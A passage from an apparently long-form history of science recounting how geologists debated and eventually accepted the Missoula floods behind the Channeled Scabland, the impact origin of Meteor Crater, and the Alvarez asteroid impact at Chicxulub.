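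Bretz (1927) answered this serious alternative in detail in *The Spokane Flood*. He said that the ordinary valley stopped where the slope flattened out and had never reached the river, and that a Columbia creeping eastwards would have destroyed gravel bars 30 to 45 metres high that were still standing in its path. He also asked how the water had got into the three channels. To cross the divide at their head, it had to stand about 105 metres deep in a neighbouring valley that sloped steeply away to the west, but McKnight had ruled out any extraordinary depth. Bretz seems to have had the stronger argument, although he conceded that the bars might belong to a later ice advance and that "perhaps neither of us is right" about how the river had left them.

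G. R. Mansfield doubted that water could erode basalt so fast. Grinding the rock away would have been too slow, but basalt cracks into columns as it cools, and deep, fast water can pull the columns out whole. USGS describes the flood carrying off blocks more than 9 metres across.

Oscar Meinzer had studied the groundwater of the Quincy Basin and knew that Bretz was right about its four outlets. He thought the Columbia, swollen with meltwater, had cut them one at a time at different levels, and that later movements of the Earth's crust had brought them to the same height. This was the weakest of the five criticisms because it required a coincidence for which he had no separate evidence.

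McKnight and Meinzer, two of the critics in the printed account, had both published work on the area, although the website glaciers.us repeats a common claim that only one of the critics had been there.

Pardee also attended, but he commented only on how fast broken rock collects at the foot of cliffs. Bretz later suspected that Alden had talked Pardee out of a flood hypothesis. He had some grounds for this, since Alden had written to his own superior in September 1922 that Pardee's findings near Spokane required caution and that conditions weighed "against premature publication".

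Bretz changed his mind about the source in 1928, and in December 1929 he told the Geological Society of America that the ice dam holding back Lake Missoula had burst. This only partly answered Gilluly, because ice-dammed lakes can also drain slowly and nobody had yet shown that this one had emptied suddenly. Most geologists remained unconvinced for decades, so the lack of a known source can't fully explain their resistance.

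### Flint's rival and Dana's flood

Other geologists tried to explain the scablands with less water. In 1933 Ira Allison, of Oregon State College, proposed that jams of floating ice had dammed the Columbia and raised the water until it spilled over the divides. He said he hoped this version would make such a flood "more generally acceptable". The glacial geologist William Hobbs argued in the 1940s that a lobe of the ice sheet had scraped out the scablands. In ten weeks of fieldwork there, Bretz had looked for the unsorted debris that glaciers leave and found none.

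Richard Foster Flint of Yale, later the author of the standard textbooks on glacial geology, published the most serious rival in 1938. He had spent a summer on the largest scabland tract. In his account ordinary meltwater streams did the work in four steps:

1. Streams of normal size flowed off the ice sheet and into the existing valleys.
2. A landslide or a mass of ice blocked the Columbia far downstream and created a lake. The streams slowed down as they approached it, dropped their gravel and gradually filled their valleys.
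3. On top of this fill the streams wandered from side to side and cut steep banks in the loess hills.
4. The lake drained, and the streams cut down through the gravel. Where they happened to lie above a buried ridge, they sawed a notch through it. The leftover gravel formed terraces, some of which came to look like bars.

Flint's explanation accounted for the crossed divides without deep water, and he had evidence for it. The tops of some gravel mounds cut across the layers inside them, as they would if a stream had eroded an older deposit. He also pointed to scabland along the Snake River in Idaho, where nobody had proposed an unusual flood. In 1968 Harold Malde showed that another gigantic flood, from Lake Bonneville in Utah, had created the Idaho scabland.

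Bretz had considered a similar explanation in 1923 and rejected it. It required streams to cut the canyons, fill them with gravel and then remove most of it, yet lakes still stood in the rock basins on the channel floors. In 1941 Allison added that the lake beds were younger than the scabland gravel, so Flint's lake couldn't have caused the filling. He also thought that Flint's "leisurely" streams could not have cut deep basins in solid rock.

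Flint had a respectable reason to distrust glacial floods. In 1882 James Dana, Yale's most famous geologist, had attributed landforms in the Connecticut valley to an immense flood from the melting ice sheet. Flint made part of his early reputation by showing that stagnant ice had produced them instead. British geologists had likewise reinterpreted the diluvium in the 1840s as the work of glaciers rather than a great flood. A careful geologist who knew both cases would have thought Bretz's flood unlikely before looking at the plateau. But two failures are too few to give a reliable base rate, and they have little bearing on the Snake valley gravel, which Bretz's critics never explained well.

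### How the matter was settled

In June 1940 the American Association for the Advancement of Science met in Seattle, and most of the speakers on the scablands were expected to argue against Bretz. He stayed away, saying that his evidence was all in print. Pardee gave a paper there on Camas Prairie, a basin in Montana once covered by Lake Missoula. The basin floor had ripple marks like those on a sandy stream bed, but they were made of coarse gravel and were up to 15 metres high and 150 metres apart.

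Neither still water nor a lake draining over many years would have made ripples of gravel. Pardee also described badly eroded narrows between the lake's basins, and gravel heaped high on the sides where the current had swirled. He concluded that the ice dam had failed suddenly. According to the encyclopedia article *Missoula floods*, he estimated that it had taken a current of more than 70 kilometres an hour to move the largest boulders.

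Pardee didn't say where the water had gone, but members of the audience immediately saw the connection to the scablands. On the field trip after the meeting, Flint led 34 geologists to places he thought supported his account. At each stop some of them, especially Aaron Waters, explained the same rocks by a flood from Lake Missoula. Pardee published his full paper in 1942, after he retired and no longer needed Alden's approval.

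The ripples showed that the lake had emptied quickly, but a defender of Flint could still say that ordinary streams had shaped the plateau. In 1952 Bretz, then about 70, returned to test that claim with George Neff of the federal Bureau of Reclamation, which was building an irrigation project there. H. T. U. Smith of the University of Massachusetts joined them as the "skeptic for all identifications and interpretations". They described this arrangement as a safeguard against the attachment to a single theory that Chamberlin, one of Bretz's teachers at Chicago, had warned about.

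The irrigation project supplied fresh excavations and much better maps. The cuts showed that the gravel mounds were bars that had formed under water, as Bretz had said in 1923. The maps and photographs showed giant ripples on top of many of the bars. One set crossed Staircase Rapids Bar, which Flint had identified as a river terrace. A stream cutting down through old gravel leaves a terrace without ripples of that size on top. The three men published these results in 1956, and by the 1960s most geologists accepted the flood.

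From 1973 onwards, Baker and others worked out the hydraulics and found that the physics of deep, fast water agreed with the field evidence. In the early 1970s, spacecraft also photographed channels on Mars that resembled the scablands. This resemblance adds little to the case for a flood in Washington, though it is often presented as the final vindication of Bretz, because scientists inferred floods on Mars largely from the channels' similarity to the scablands. But together with discoveries of other ice-age floods in Utah and Siberia, the comparison made such floods look like a general process rather than a single freak event.

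### From one flood to many

Geologists accepted the core of Bretz's hypothesis and changed much of the rest. Until 1928, he had the wrong source for the floodwater. His 1923 map misplaced the edge of the ice sheet in the north-east, where there had been a lake. He also thought there had been one great flood, during a glaciation older than the last one. *The Lake Missoula Floods and the Channeled Scabland* (Bretz, 1969) instead describes "repeated catastrophic outbursts" of Lake Missoula.

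The floods recurred because, after an ice dam fails, the glacier can advance again, block the same valley and fill a new lake. Richard Waitt made the case for regular, repeated floods in 1985, and the main dispute since then has been how many there were. The National Park Service's *Learn About the Park* gives the number as dozens, and its *Ice Age Floods* dates them to between about 18,000 and 15,000 years ago. *A Medley of Potpourri* gives 40 or more. According to Bjornstad (2008), geologists have proposed as many as 100 for the last glaciation alone, and some earlier glaciations produced similar floods.

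The erosion is also more plausible if there were many floods. A Medley of Potpourri puts the rock and soil removed at 210 cubic kilometres. If Lake Missoula had emptied only once, its 2,000 cubic kilometres of water would have had to carry debris equal to about a tenth of the water's volume. With 40 floods of that size, the average falls to about a quarter of one percent. This calculation is crude, since the floods differed in size and other lakes and meltwater may have contributed. But it suggests that Alden and Mansfield had good reason to doubt that a single short flood caused all the erosion.

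### Whether Lyell's doctrine blocked the inquiry

Baker, who interviewed Bretz and several of his contemporaries, thinks the critics made a basic reasoning mistake by letting Lyell's uniformitarianism limit what they could consider. He writes in *J Harlen Bretz and the Cataclysmic Late Pleistocene Mega-Flooding Origin*, a 2023 anniversary essay, that this philosophy dominated geologists' thinking and textbooks by the early twentieth century. National Geographic (2017) gives a stronger version, in which geologists found Bretz unacceptable because he seemed to be leading them back to the days when catastrophes were used to support theology.

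The critics' writings offer some support for this. McKnight counted it as "a further advantage" of his explanation that it involved "no catastrophic element". Allison expected a smaller flood to be received more favorably. Bretz wrote in 1929 that people had warned him "times without number" that nobody would believe him. Meinzer's moving crust and Flint's filling and emptying of valleys were more complicated explanations than a flood, which suggests that both men were willing to accept considerable complexity to avoid one.

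Baker reports that the five critics of 1927 raised objections about the volume of water, the time available, the hardness of basalt, and the heights of particular channels. They did not need Lyell's doctrine to see that a volcano could not melt that much ice. Alden, the most cautious of them, did not object to floods in general. A year later he lectured to the same society on a flood in Wyoming, which the Geological Society of Washington's *Meeting 434* lists as the Gros Ventre flood of 1927. That flood occurred when a natural dam gave way, though it was far smaller than the one Bretz proposed.

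Bretz was still able to publish and get funding. He had joined the editorial board of the *Journal of Geology* shortly before it printed his debacle paper, and Baker thinks he was able to approve it himself. But the Geological Society of America also published his study of the gravel bars and later paid for the 1952 fieldwork, and the American Geographical Society published his monograph on Grand Coulee. Hobbs had more trouble publishing, even though his explanation required no flood. Reviewers for both of the societies that had funded his research rejected his manuscript.

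Some leading geologists also wanted bolder ideas. William Morris Davis, whose moderate view of uniformitarianism the previous section described, gave an address in 1925 on "the value of outrageous geological hypotheses". He asked his colleagues to work out what conditions would make such a hypothesis reasonable, instead of dismissing it as impossible after a brief look. Baker, in *J Harlen Bretz (1882–1981)*, calls Bretz's flood a type example of an outrageous hypothesis. If the critics had applied Davis's advice to the Spokane Flood in 1927, they would have looked for a large body of water near the ice sheet, and Pardee had described one seventeen years earlier.

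Doctrine therefore seems unnecessary to explain why geologists rejected Bretz's flood in 1927, since strict uniformitarianism was not the orthodox view and Bretz had no workable source for the water. A general preference for gradual explanations more plausibly helps explain why the dispute lasted so long after 1928, but there were other reasons. Few geologists had seen the scablands, good maps did not exist until the irrigation surveys, and Pardee did not describe his ripples until 1940. Those reasons no longer applied after 1956, yet the 1971 edition of Flint's textbook gave the scablands a single sentence, which attributed them to the "overflow of an ice-margin lake" and did not mention a catastrophic flood. Flint may have been loyal to Lyell, or he may only have been reluctant to give up his own 1938 explanation.

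## Meteor Crater and the recognition of impact craters on Earth

Grove Karl Gilbert, chief geologist of the USGS in the early 1890s, gave up his correct explanation of Meteor Crater in Arizona as soon as it failed two tests, whereas Flint kept his explanation of the scablands for decades after the evidence had turned against it.

Meteor Crater, which Gilbert knew as Coon Butte, is a bowl 1,220 metres across and 180 metres deep in a plain of flat-lying limestone and sandstone. Masaitis's *The Meteor Crater, Arizona* gives its age as about 50,000 years. Broken rock forms a raised rim around it, and thousands of pieces of metallic iron lay on the rim and the plain. In 1891 the mineralogist A. E. Foote recognised the iron as meteoritic, but he did not try to explain the crater.

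### Gilbert's two tests

In *The Origin of Hypotheses, Illustrated by the Discussion of a Topographic Problem* (1896), Gilbert used the crater to show how scientists arrive at hypotheses, which he thought they always did by analogy with something already explained. Raindrops leave pits in mud and cannonballs leave them in armour plate, so when he heard Foote describe a crater surrounded by meteorites, he suggested that a much larger meteorite had made it. He had no prejudice against impacts, and in 1893 he had argued in print that they made the Moon's craters.

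His colleague Willard Johnson visited the site first and favored a steam explosion as the explanation for the crater. In Johnson's account, volcanic heat had boiled water deep in the rock until the rock above gave way, and the iron had fallen in the same place by coincidence.

Gilbert used Chamberlin's method of multiple working hypotheses to decide between the two explanations. If a meteorite had made the hole, he reasoned, it must still be under the floor. He could not afford to drill for it, so he devised two indirect tests:

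1. An explosion would throw out exactly as much rock as the hole had contained, so the material of the rim would just refill it. A buried meteorite would take up part of the hole, and some of the rim would be left over.
2. A mass of iron large enough to make the crater would deflect a compass needle nearby.

Before he set out, Gilbert thought impact the more likely explanation because of where the iron lay. The United States had 165 recorded meteorite falls, and he estimated the odds against one of them coinciding with the crater by chance as at least 800 to 1. He added that this did not make a common cause 800 times as probable as an accident. In Bayesian terms, 800 was the likelihood ratio, not the posterior odds. A geologist who at first thought steam fifty times as likely as impact would still have ended with odds of 16 to 1 in favour of impact.

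In late 1891 Gilbert spent two weeks at the crater with Marcus Baker, an expert in magnetic measurement. He calculated the volume of the rim as 82 million cubic yards (about 63 million cubic metres) and got the same figure for the hole. He had estimated, from experiments in which clay balls struck a clay target, that the meteorite was probably 1,500 feet (460 metres) across and possibly half that. The larger body would have left 60 million cubic yards more rock in the rim than the hole could hold, and the smaller one 7.5 million.

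Baker's compass readings were the same everywhere, within instrument error. Later tests beside iron cannon in the Washington Navy Yard indicated that the instruments would have detected a 1,500-foot ball of iron less than 80 kilometres down.

Gilbert therefore accepted the steam explosion, after roughly calculating that water in the sandstone could have supplied about enough energy. In 1888 steam had blown a hole with nineteen times the crater's volume out of the Japanese volcano Bandai, and hundreds of volcanic vents lay within 80 kilometres of the Arizona crater. He also cited a similar round crater at Lonar in India, which geologists there attributed to a volcanic explosion. That comparison misled him, because geologists now recognise Lonar as an impact crater too.

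Gilbert's main mistake was about the meteorite's size. Modern estimates put it at about 300,000 tons, which would make an iron ball some 42 metres across. That ball would fill less than a thousandth of the hole, and nobody could measure an eroded rim precisely enough to notice the difference. The volume test therefore could not distinguish a steam explosion from the actual impact. The magnetic test was more sensitive and, by Gilbert's own figures, would probably have detected even this smaller ball if it had survived intact. The two results were good evidence against a large intact meteorite, but Gilbert took them as evidence against any impact, and so dismissed an 800-to-1 coincidence that still needed explaining.

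Gilbert knew his conclusion had a weak point. Edwin Howell, who had handled much of the iron, told him that the pieces looked like complete objects rather than fragments. They might once have been embedded in stony material that had since weathered away, in which case the buried body could be huge but only faintly magnetic. Howell also suggested that the shock had compressed the rock underneath and made room for the meteorite. Gilbert published both objections, called them "eminently pertinent", and used them to show that no scientific result is beyond question.

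The USGS was less open-minded and, according to Masaitis, long held to a volcanic origin. *The Great Barringer Meteor Crater*, an encyclopedia article, treats the controversy as a warning about prejudice and the selective use of evidence. This seems unfair to Gilbert, but it fits some of what happened after him.

### Barringer and the missing iron

Daniel Barringer, a mining engineer from Philadelphia, heard about the crater in 1902 and thought the buried meteorite could make him rich. He founded the Standard Iron Company to mine it before he visited the site. His partner, Benjamin Tilghman, was an expert on projectiles.

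In December 1905 the Academy of Natural Sciences of Philadelphia announced the conclusion that an impact had made the crater. Its notice, *Coon Mountain and its Crater* (1905), reported that the meteorites had fallen at the same time as the crater formed, that meteoritic material lay 150 metres below the middle of the crater floor, and that sandstone that seemed undisturbed lay less than 300 metres below it.

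Fairchild (1907), in *Origin of Meteor Crater (Coon Butte), Arizona*, set out the evidence after visiting the site. Some of it was of kinds that Gilbert had not had:

- The drills reached intact red sandstone beneath the crater, so no volcanic pipe of any size came up from below. Nor had anyone found the mineral deposits that hot springs leave.
- Much of the debris was sandstone crushed to a white powder, half of it fine enough to pass through holes of about 0.15 millimetres. Tilghman produced almost the same powder by firing a high-powered rifle at a block of the sandstone. Steam would have shattered the rock without crushing the individual grains.
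- Some of the sandstone had melted into a froth so light that it floated on water.
- Lumps of meteoritic iron lay up to 8 metres deep in the debris on the outer slopes, which meant that they had landed while the debris was still falling.

Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* adds that the debris on the rim lay in reverse order, with rock from the deepest layers on top.

The buried lumps of iron mattered most because of what they implied about timing. Gilbert had only needed to assume that the iron fell where the steam explosion happened, possibly thousands of years before or after it. After 1905, anyone defending the steam explanation also had to assume that the two happened at the same time.

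Barringer overstated this point. In *Further Notes on Meteor Crater, Arizona* (1914), he repeated an argument by the Princeton physicist William Magie, who multiplied three estimates: odds of many millions to one against the shared location, many millions more against the shared location and time, and millions again against steam making so symmetrical a crater. The second figure already includes the first, so Magie counted the location twice. He also treated the result as the probability that steam had made the crater, an error Gilbert had explicitly avoided eighteen years earlier.

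Barringer was also sure the meteorite was still there. He thought it weighed 5 to 10 million tons and had been moving fairly slowly, since it had melted so little rock. He had first drilled in the middle because a round crater suggested a vertical fall. Then, according to Time's *Great Fall*, he fired bullets into clay and found that they left round holes even when they hit at a slant. He decided the meteorite had come from the north and lay under the south wall, where a block of rock half a mile long stood 32 metres above its proper level.

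Other supporters of the impact hypothesis disagreed with Barringer about the iron. Fairchild wrote that the meteorite's size depended on its unknown speed, and that failing to find it would not disprove an impact. George Merrill of the US National Museum, who studied the altered sandstone, suggested that much of the meteorite had evaporated. Barringer argued with them as well as with those who thought steam had formed the crater. As long as he insisted that there were millions of tons of iron, sceptics could fairly ask him to produce it. In 1914 he complained that, as far as he knew, nobody from the USGS had examined the crater since the drilling.

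When a drill jammed 419 metres down, Barringer concluded that it had struck the iron. Time's *Meteor Crater* reported that his miners claimed to have reached the main body, but nobody ever brought it to the surface. Linda Hall Library's *Daniel Moreau Barringer* says the search cost hundreds of thousands of dollars over twenty years.

In 1929 the astronomer Forest Ray Moulton estimated the meteorite's weight from the energy needed to throw the rock out of the crater. Masaitis reports Moulton's estimate as no more than 500,000 tons, and The Helena Independent's *Swarm of Small Meteors as Cause of Vast Crater* (1930) reports it as 300,000. Moulton added that the explosion must have scattered much of that mass. Barringer had been right that a meteorite made the crater, but he was wrong about what had happened to it. Moulton sent his conclusions to the president of the mining company in late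 November, and Barringer died of a heart attack on 30 November.

### Why a fast impact acts like an explosion

The energy of a moving body is

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. Since the speed is squared, a body that moves ten times as fast carries a hundred times the energy. The Earth's gravity alone would bring anything falling from deep space to about 11 kilometres a second. Air slows small meteorites to a modest speed before they land, which is why the pieces on the plain survived, but it has much less effect on a body weighing many thousands of tons.

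*Mystery of Arizona's Meteor Crater Solved*, a news report on a model by the planetary scientist Jay Melosh, says that about half of a 300,000-ton meteorite was still intact when it struck at 12 kilometres a second. Taking that half as 150 million kilograms:

E = ½ × 150,000,000 × 12,000² ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁶ joules

This is the energy of about 2.6 million tons of TNT. The table gives the energy per kilogram at three speeds. The highest speed, about 50 times the speed of sound, comes from the American Museum of Natural History's *Meteor Crater*.

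| Speed | Energy per kilogram | Compared with TNT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 km a second (a rifle bullet) | 0.3 million joules | 0.08 times |
| 12 km a second | 72 million joules | 17 times |
| 17 km a second | 145 million joules | 35 times |

At 12 kilometres a second, each kilogram of iron carries roughly nine times the energy needed to melt and vaporise it. Much of that energy goes into the ground, so some of the iron does not vaporise, but the meteorite cannot stay whole.

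The same physics explains the round shape. The meteorite stops within a small fraction of a second, in a space far smaller than the final crater, so its energy is released from almost a single point, as in a bomb. A shock wave then spreads in all directions and digs the hole. The meteorite's direction hardly affects the crater's outline unless it arrives at a very low angle. The New Zealand astronomer Charles Gifford argued this in 1924 about the Moon, where the roundness of nearly all the craters had seemed to be evidence against impacts.

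Gilbert had reasoned from clay balls and Barringer from bullets, the best examples they had. Such projectiles are far too slow to explode on impact, so anyone reasoning from them would expect to find a large meteorite at the bottom of the crater. Barringer's estimate of 10 million tons is too high even by the simple formula. A meteorite of that mass with only the energy calculated above would have arrived at about 1.5 kilometres a second, far below the speed that Earth's gravity would have given it.

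The iron was eventually found, but in a form that nobody could mine. The meteorite collector Harvey Nininger discovered that the soil around the crater was full of tiny metallic droplets, rich in nickel and cobalt, that had condensed from the vaporised meteorite or splashed from its molten part. Meteorite Times' *Impact Power and the Tiniest Proof* puts their total weight at thousands of tons and reports that Barringer and Tilghman had both seen them without realising what they were.

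### Coesite and the "cryptovolcanic" structures

Most astronomers accepted the impact explanation, but Masaitis writes that few other researchers did until the end of the 1940s. In 1937 the National Park Service geologist Vincent Vandiver still summarised several rival theories in his report *Meteor Crater, Arizona*.

Eugene Shoemaker of the USGS mapped craters that underground nuclear explosions had left in Nevada. He found that the blasts had bent the surrounding layers upwards and folded them back over the rim, upside down, just as at Meteor Crater. This confirmed that a sudden release of energy at shallow depth could make such a crater, but it could not rule out a steam explosion, which also releases its energy underground.

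The decisive evidence was shock metamorphism, the changes in minerals caused by the extreme pressures of an impact. Shoemaker sent samples of the crater's sandstone to the mineralogist Edward Chao, who found that they contained coesite, a dense form of quartz that chemists had made in the laboratory only a few years earlier. Chao, Shoemaker and Beth Madsen reported the discovery in July 1960.

According to Masaitis, coesite forms only at pressures above 15,000 atmospheres. Overlying rock exerts that pressure only at a depth of about 57 kilometres, and the Arizona sandstone had never been nearly that deep. Steam could not have produced the pressure either, because the thin cover of rock would have burst at a much lower pressure. Researchers then found that the same samples contained stishovite, an even denser form of silica that needs still higher pressure to form.

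Barringer had argued similarly in 1914 that no volcanic outburst was known to have melted quartz so suddenly, but a critic could reply that volcanoes might do things nobody had yet seen. Coesite was stronger evidence because forming it required a measured pressure that steam could not reach. It also helped that the new evidence came from inside the USGS.

Geologists could now apply the test elsewhere. They had long known of circular areas of broken and uplifted rock without any lava, such as the Steinheim Basin in Germany. They called these areas "cryptovolcanic" because they supposed, as Johnson had of the Arizona crater, that hidden volcanic gas had exploded beneath them.

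The American geologist Robert Dietz thought many of these structures were the worn-down remains of impact craters. His evidence was shatter cones, cone-shaped fractures with fine ridges spreading from the tip. The tips point towards the source of the shock. When Dietz worked out how the cones had lain before the rock tilted, he found they pointed upwards, so the shock had come from above.

Walter Bucher, the leading American defender of the volcanic explanation, replied that several of the structures lay along folds and other lines of weakness in the crust, where gas might be expected to escape. Meteorites would be no more likely to fall there than elsewhere. The objection was reasonable, but a few structures can line up by chance, and hidden gas could not explain the shocked minerals. In 1961 Shoemaker and Chao reported coesite from the Ries, a 24-kilometre-wide basin in southern Germany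 that most geologists had considered volcanic. Masaitis writes that by the mid-1960s researchers had shown several of the disputed structures to be eroded impact craters.

Some craters had been correctly classified as volcanic, including the Eifel craters in Germany, which Gilbert had cited alongside Lonar. Shocked minerals can also identify an impact even when nobody has found its crater, as shocked quartz did for the impact at the end of the Cretaceous. Geologists still dispute some of the weaker markers proposed for other impacts.

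Masaitis described the number of known impact structures as "approaching two hundred". In a 2021 review, the geologist Thomas Kenkmann counted 198 confirmed structures and another 10 for which the evidence of shock was not yet good enough. The Earth Impact Database, a catalogue kept in Canada, lists about 190. Both lists require shocked minerals, shatter cones or remains of the meteorite, because a round shape is not enough to confirm an impact.

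## The Alvarez asteroid impact and the Chicxulub crater

In the mid-1970s the American geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long it had taken a layer of clay about a centimetre thick to form. The clay lies in a gorge near Gubbio, in central Italy, between limestones that settled on an ancient sea floor. The limestone below is full of shells of foraminifera, which are single-celled sea creatures, but just above the clay only a few tiny species remain. The clay therefore marks the end of the Cretaceous, when the dinosaurs also disappeared. If the clay had formed in a few years, the extinction in the sea had been sudden, but if it had taken many thousands, the extinction could have been slow.

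His father Luis, a physicist at Berkeley, suggested using cosmic dust to measure how long the clay took to build up. The dust falls on the Earth at a fairly steady rate and contains far more iridium, a metal related to platinum, than ordinary rock does. *A Flashback on the Dawn of the Meteorite Impact/Extinction Theory* (Smit, 2012) gives iridium concentrations of about 500 parts per billion for meteorites and 0.02 for the Earth's crust. The clay would have collected a measurable amount of iridium from the dust only if it had built up slowly.

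The nuclear chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel measured the iridium by bombarding samples with neutrons. Iridium absorbs neutrons easily and becomes radioactive, then gives off gamma rays of two recognisable energies. The team expected a fraction of a part per billion at most, but the concentration rose from about 0.3 parts per billion in the limestone to about 9 in the clay.

Iridium could not show how long the Gubbio clay took to form, because the clay held too much of it, roughly 80 grams under each square kilometre. By modern estimates, about 40,000 tonnes of cosmic dust reach the Earth each year, carrying about 20 kilograms of iridium, or 0.04 milligrams per square kilometre. At that rate the clay would have taken about two million years to form. But it lies within rock that records a single reversal of the Earth's magnetic field, which lasted only about half a million years.

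*Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (Alvarez et al., June 1980) reported iridium at about 30 times the background level at Gubbio, 160 times at Stevns Klint in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand. Geologists call a concentration this far above the normal level in the crust an iridium anomaly. Finding anomalies on opposite sides of the world made a local cause unlikely.

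Jan Smit, then a young Dutch geologist, had nearly found the iridium first. In 1977 he had a hundred samples from Caravaca in Spain analysed by the same neutron method. The results showed unusual amounts of nickel, chromium, cobalt, arsenic and antimony in the boundary clay, but no iridium. After Smit read about the Gubbio result in *New Scientist* in May 1979, his colleague Jan Hertogen looked again and quickly found it. Danish researchers had also come close in 1973, when they measured high chromium and nickel in the Stevns Klint clay. They compared the clay with black shales but did not investigate further.

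### Earlier proposals

The idea of a deadly impact predated 1980. In 1956 M. W. de Laubenfels proposed that the heat from a large meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. The kilometre-wide asteroid Hermes had recently passed close to the Earth, and he estimated that a 10-kilometre body should strike two or three times in half a billion years. Smit notes that astronomers later confirmed that figure. In 1973 the chemist Harold Urey advised geologists to look for tiny glass beads from impacts at the boundaries between geological periods. He looked for them at the end-Cretaceous boundary and found none.

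De Laubenfels was right about the event and its frequency, but he gave palaeontologists no reason to prefer his explanation to disease or egg-eating mammals. Smit writes that de Laubenfels launched the idea "without a scrap of evidence". When specialists met in Ottawa in November 1976 to discuss the cause of the extinction, they considered exploding stars, solar flares and volcanoes, but nobody mentioned a meteorite. This makes the case a poor example of a good hypothesis being rejected.

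Many other explanations of the extinction had also been proposed. In a 1982 talk, Luis Alvarez recalled that Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, said he had already published several papers on the cause, so "at least n minus one of them have to be wrong". Abelson published the Alvarez team's paper too, after asking them to halve its length.

### Ruling out a supernova

A supernova, or exploding star, could also have deposited the iridium, and the palaeontologist Dale Russell and the physicist Wallace Tucker had proposed in 1971 that one killed the dinosaurs. The Berkeley team reasoned that a supernova should make plutonium-244 along with the iridium. Plutonium-244 has a half-life of about 80 million years, so any that the young Earth contained decayed long ago, but more than half of any that arrived at the end of the Cretaceous would still be in the clay. Asaro and Michel found none.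 They also found iridium's two natural isotopes in the same proportions as in ordinary solar-system material.

Smit did not immediately give up the supernova hypothesis. The plutonium test also looks a little weaker today, because many astrophysicists think that colliding neutron stars, rather than ordinary supernovae, make most of the universe's plutonium-244. The case against a supernova no longer depends on that test, since a supernova cannot explain the shocked minerals that geologists found later.

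### The size of the asteroid

The team estimated the asteroid's mass with the equation

M = sA / (0.22 f)

where s is the iridium per unit area at Gubbio, A is the Earth's surface area and f is the fraction of iridium in a typical meteorite. The number 0.22 is the share of the debris that spread worldwide. With rounded figures the calculation goes like this:

1. 80 grams per square kilometre, over 510 million square kilometres, comes to about 41,000 tonnes of iridium.
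2. Meteorites contain about half a gram of iridium per tonne, so that much iridium implies about 82 billion tonnes of asteroid.
3. If this was only 22 percent of the asteroid, the whole weighed about 370 billion tonnes.
4. At 2.2 tonnes per cubic metre, it would fill about 170 cubic kilometres, which is a ball just under 7 kilometres across.

The paper estimates that the asteroid was 6.6 kilometres in diameter. The weakest input is the assumption that 22 percent of the asteroid spread around the world, a figure the team took from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. Because the diameter depends on the cube root of the mass, a large error in that figure causes a much smaller error in the diameter. If all of the asteroid had spread around the world, the estimate would still be about 4 kilometres.

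Alvarez and colleagues made three more estimates of the asteroid's diameter, from the thickness of the clay, the number of asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit and the number of known craters, and settled on 10 kilometres, give or take 4. The asteroid and crater counts provide less independent support than they seem to, because they indicate how large a body should hit about once in 100 million years, not how large this one was.

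### Evidence that an impact happened

Iridium alone did not prove an impact. Science Frontiers (1985), a digest of unusual research, listed three other explanations that the British geologist Anthony Hallam had raised: volcanoes, a long pause in sedimentation that let cosmic dust pile up, and some chemical process that concentrated iridium in the clay.

The two million years calculated above make the pause very hard to believe. Carl Orth and colleagues ruled out a chemical process peculiar to the sea floor when they reported in 1981 that they had found the anomaly in New Mexico, in rocks that had formed in a freshwater swamp. The volcanic explanation lasted longer, because researchers found in 1983 that gas from the Hawaiian volcano Kilauea was rich in iridium.

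Smit had meanwhile found small round grains, or spherules, in the Spanish clay and interpreted them as droplets of molten rock that had solidified in flight. In 1984 Bruce Bohor of the USGS and his colleagues reported shocked quartz from the boundary in Montana. Like the quartz at Meteor Crater, it had been deformed by pressures far above those of a volcanic eruption. Critics answered that quartz from the giant volcano Toba also showed signs of shock. But most of the Toba grains had a single set of deformed planes, whereas the boundary grains had several intersecting sets, like quartz from known craters.

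Shocked quartz was the evidence that distinguished an impact from volcanoes as the source of the layer. The iridium had made volcanoes somewhat less likely, and the quartz nearly ruled them out.

### Finding the crater

In March 1986, *Dartmouth Profs Propose New Theory on Dinosaur Extinction* in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine reported that USGS scientists had identified a site in Iowa as the likely crater. The site, the Manson structure, is an impact crater, but it is only about 35 kilometres wide, and geologists later dated it to about 74 million years ago.

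The right crater had already been reported. In 1978 Glen Penfield, a geophysicist working for the Mexican state oil company Pemex, noticed a huge arc in magnetic measurements off the Yucatán coast. An older gravity map showed another arc on land, and the two arcs formed a circle. Pemex had drilled there decades earlier and hit a hard crystalline rock that its geologists thought was volcanic. Penfield and his colleague Antonio Camargo suggested an impact crater at a meeting of exploration geophysicists in October 1981, and the *Houston Chronicle* ran a story about it. Most of the people looking for the crater were at the first conference on the Alvarez hypothesis that month, in Snowbird, Utah. Pemex also restricted what the two men could publish.

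Deposits from the impact led other researchers toward the site. In 1988 Joanne Bourgeois and her colleagues described a bed of coarse sandstone at the boundary near the Brazos River in Texas and attributed it to a tsunami 50 to 100 metres high. Alan Hildebrand, then a graduate student in Arizona, traced an unusually thick layer of debris to Haiti. In 1990 the reporter who had written the *Chronicle* story told him about Penfield. In 1991 Hildebrand, Penfield, Camargo and four others proposed that the Chicxulub structure, about 180 kilometres wide and under roughly a kilometre of younger rock, was the crater. They had found shocked quartz in surviving samples from the old Pemex wells. In 1992 Carl Swisher and colleagues found that melted rock from the crater and glass from Haiti were the same age, about 65 million years. Geologists have since recalibrated the method and now put the age at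 66 million.

By 2010, geologists knew of more than 350 sites where the boundary layer survives. Schulte, Alegret and colleagues (2010) sorted them by distance from the crater in *The Chicxulub Asteroid Impact and Mass Extinction at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary*.

| Distance from Chicxulub | Deposit at the boundary |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 km | Debris 1 to more than 80 metres thick |
| 500 to 1,000 km | Centimetres to metres of spherules and sediment that waves and submarine slides moved |
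| 1,000 to 5,000 km | 2 to 10 cm of spherules, under a thin layer rich in iridium and shocked minerals |
| More than 5,000 km | 2 to 5 mm of reddish clay |

The debris layer thins with distance from Chicxulub, which would be hard to explain if the debris had come from somewhere else. Its grains of shocked quartz also get smaller with distance, and its rock fragments match the granite, limestone and dolomite under Yucatán.

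Gerta Keller of Princeton accepted that Chicxulub was an impact crater but argued that it was about 300,000 years too old to have caused the extinction. In north-eastern Mexico, beds of sandstone up to several metres thick lie between the spherules and the iridium. Keller thought these beds had built up slowly. If so, the spherules came from Chicxulub, the iridium came from a second impact, and the extinction happened long after the Chicxulub impact.

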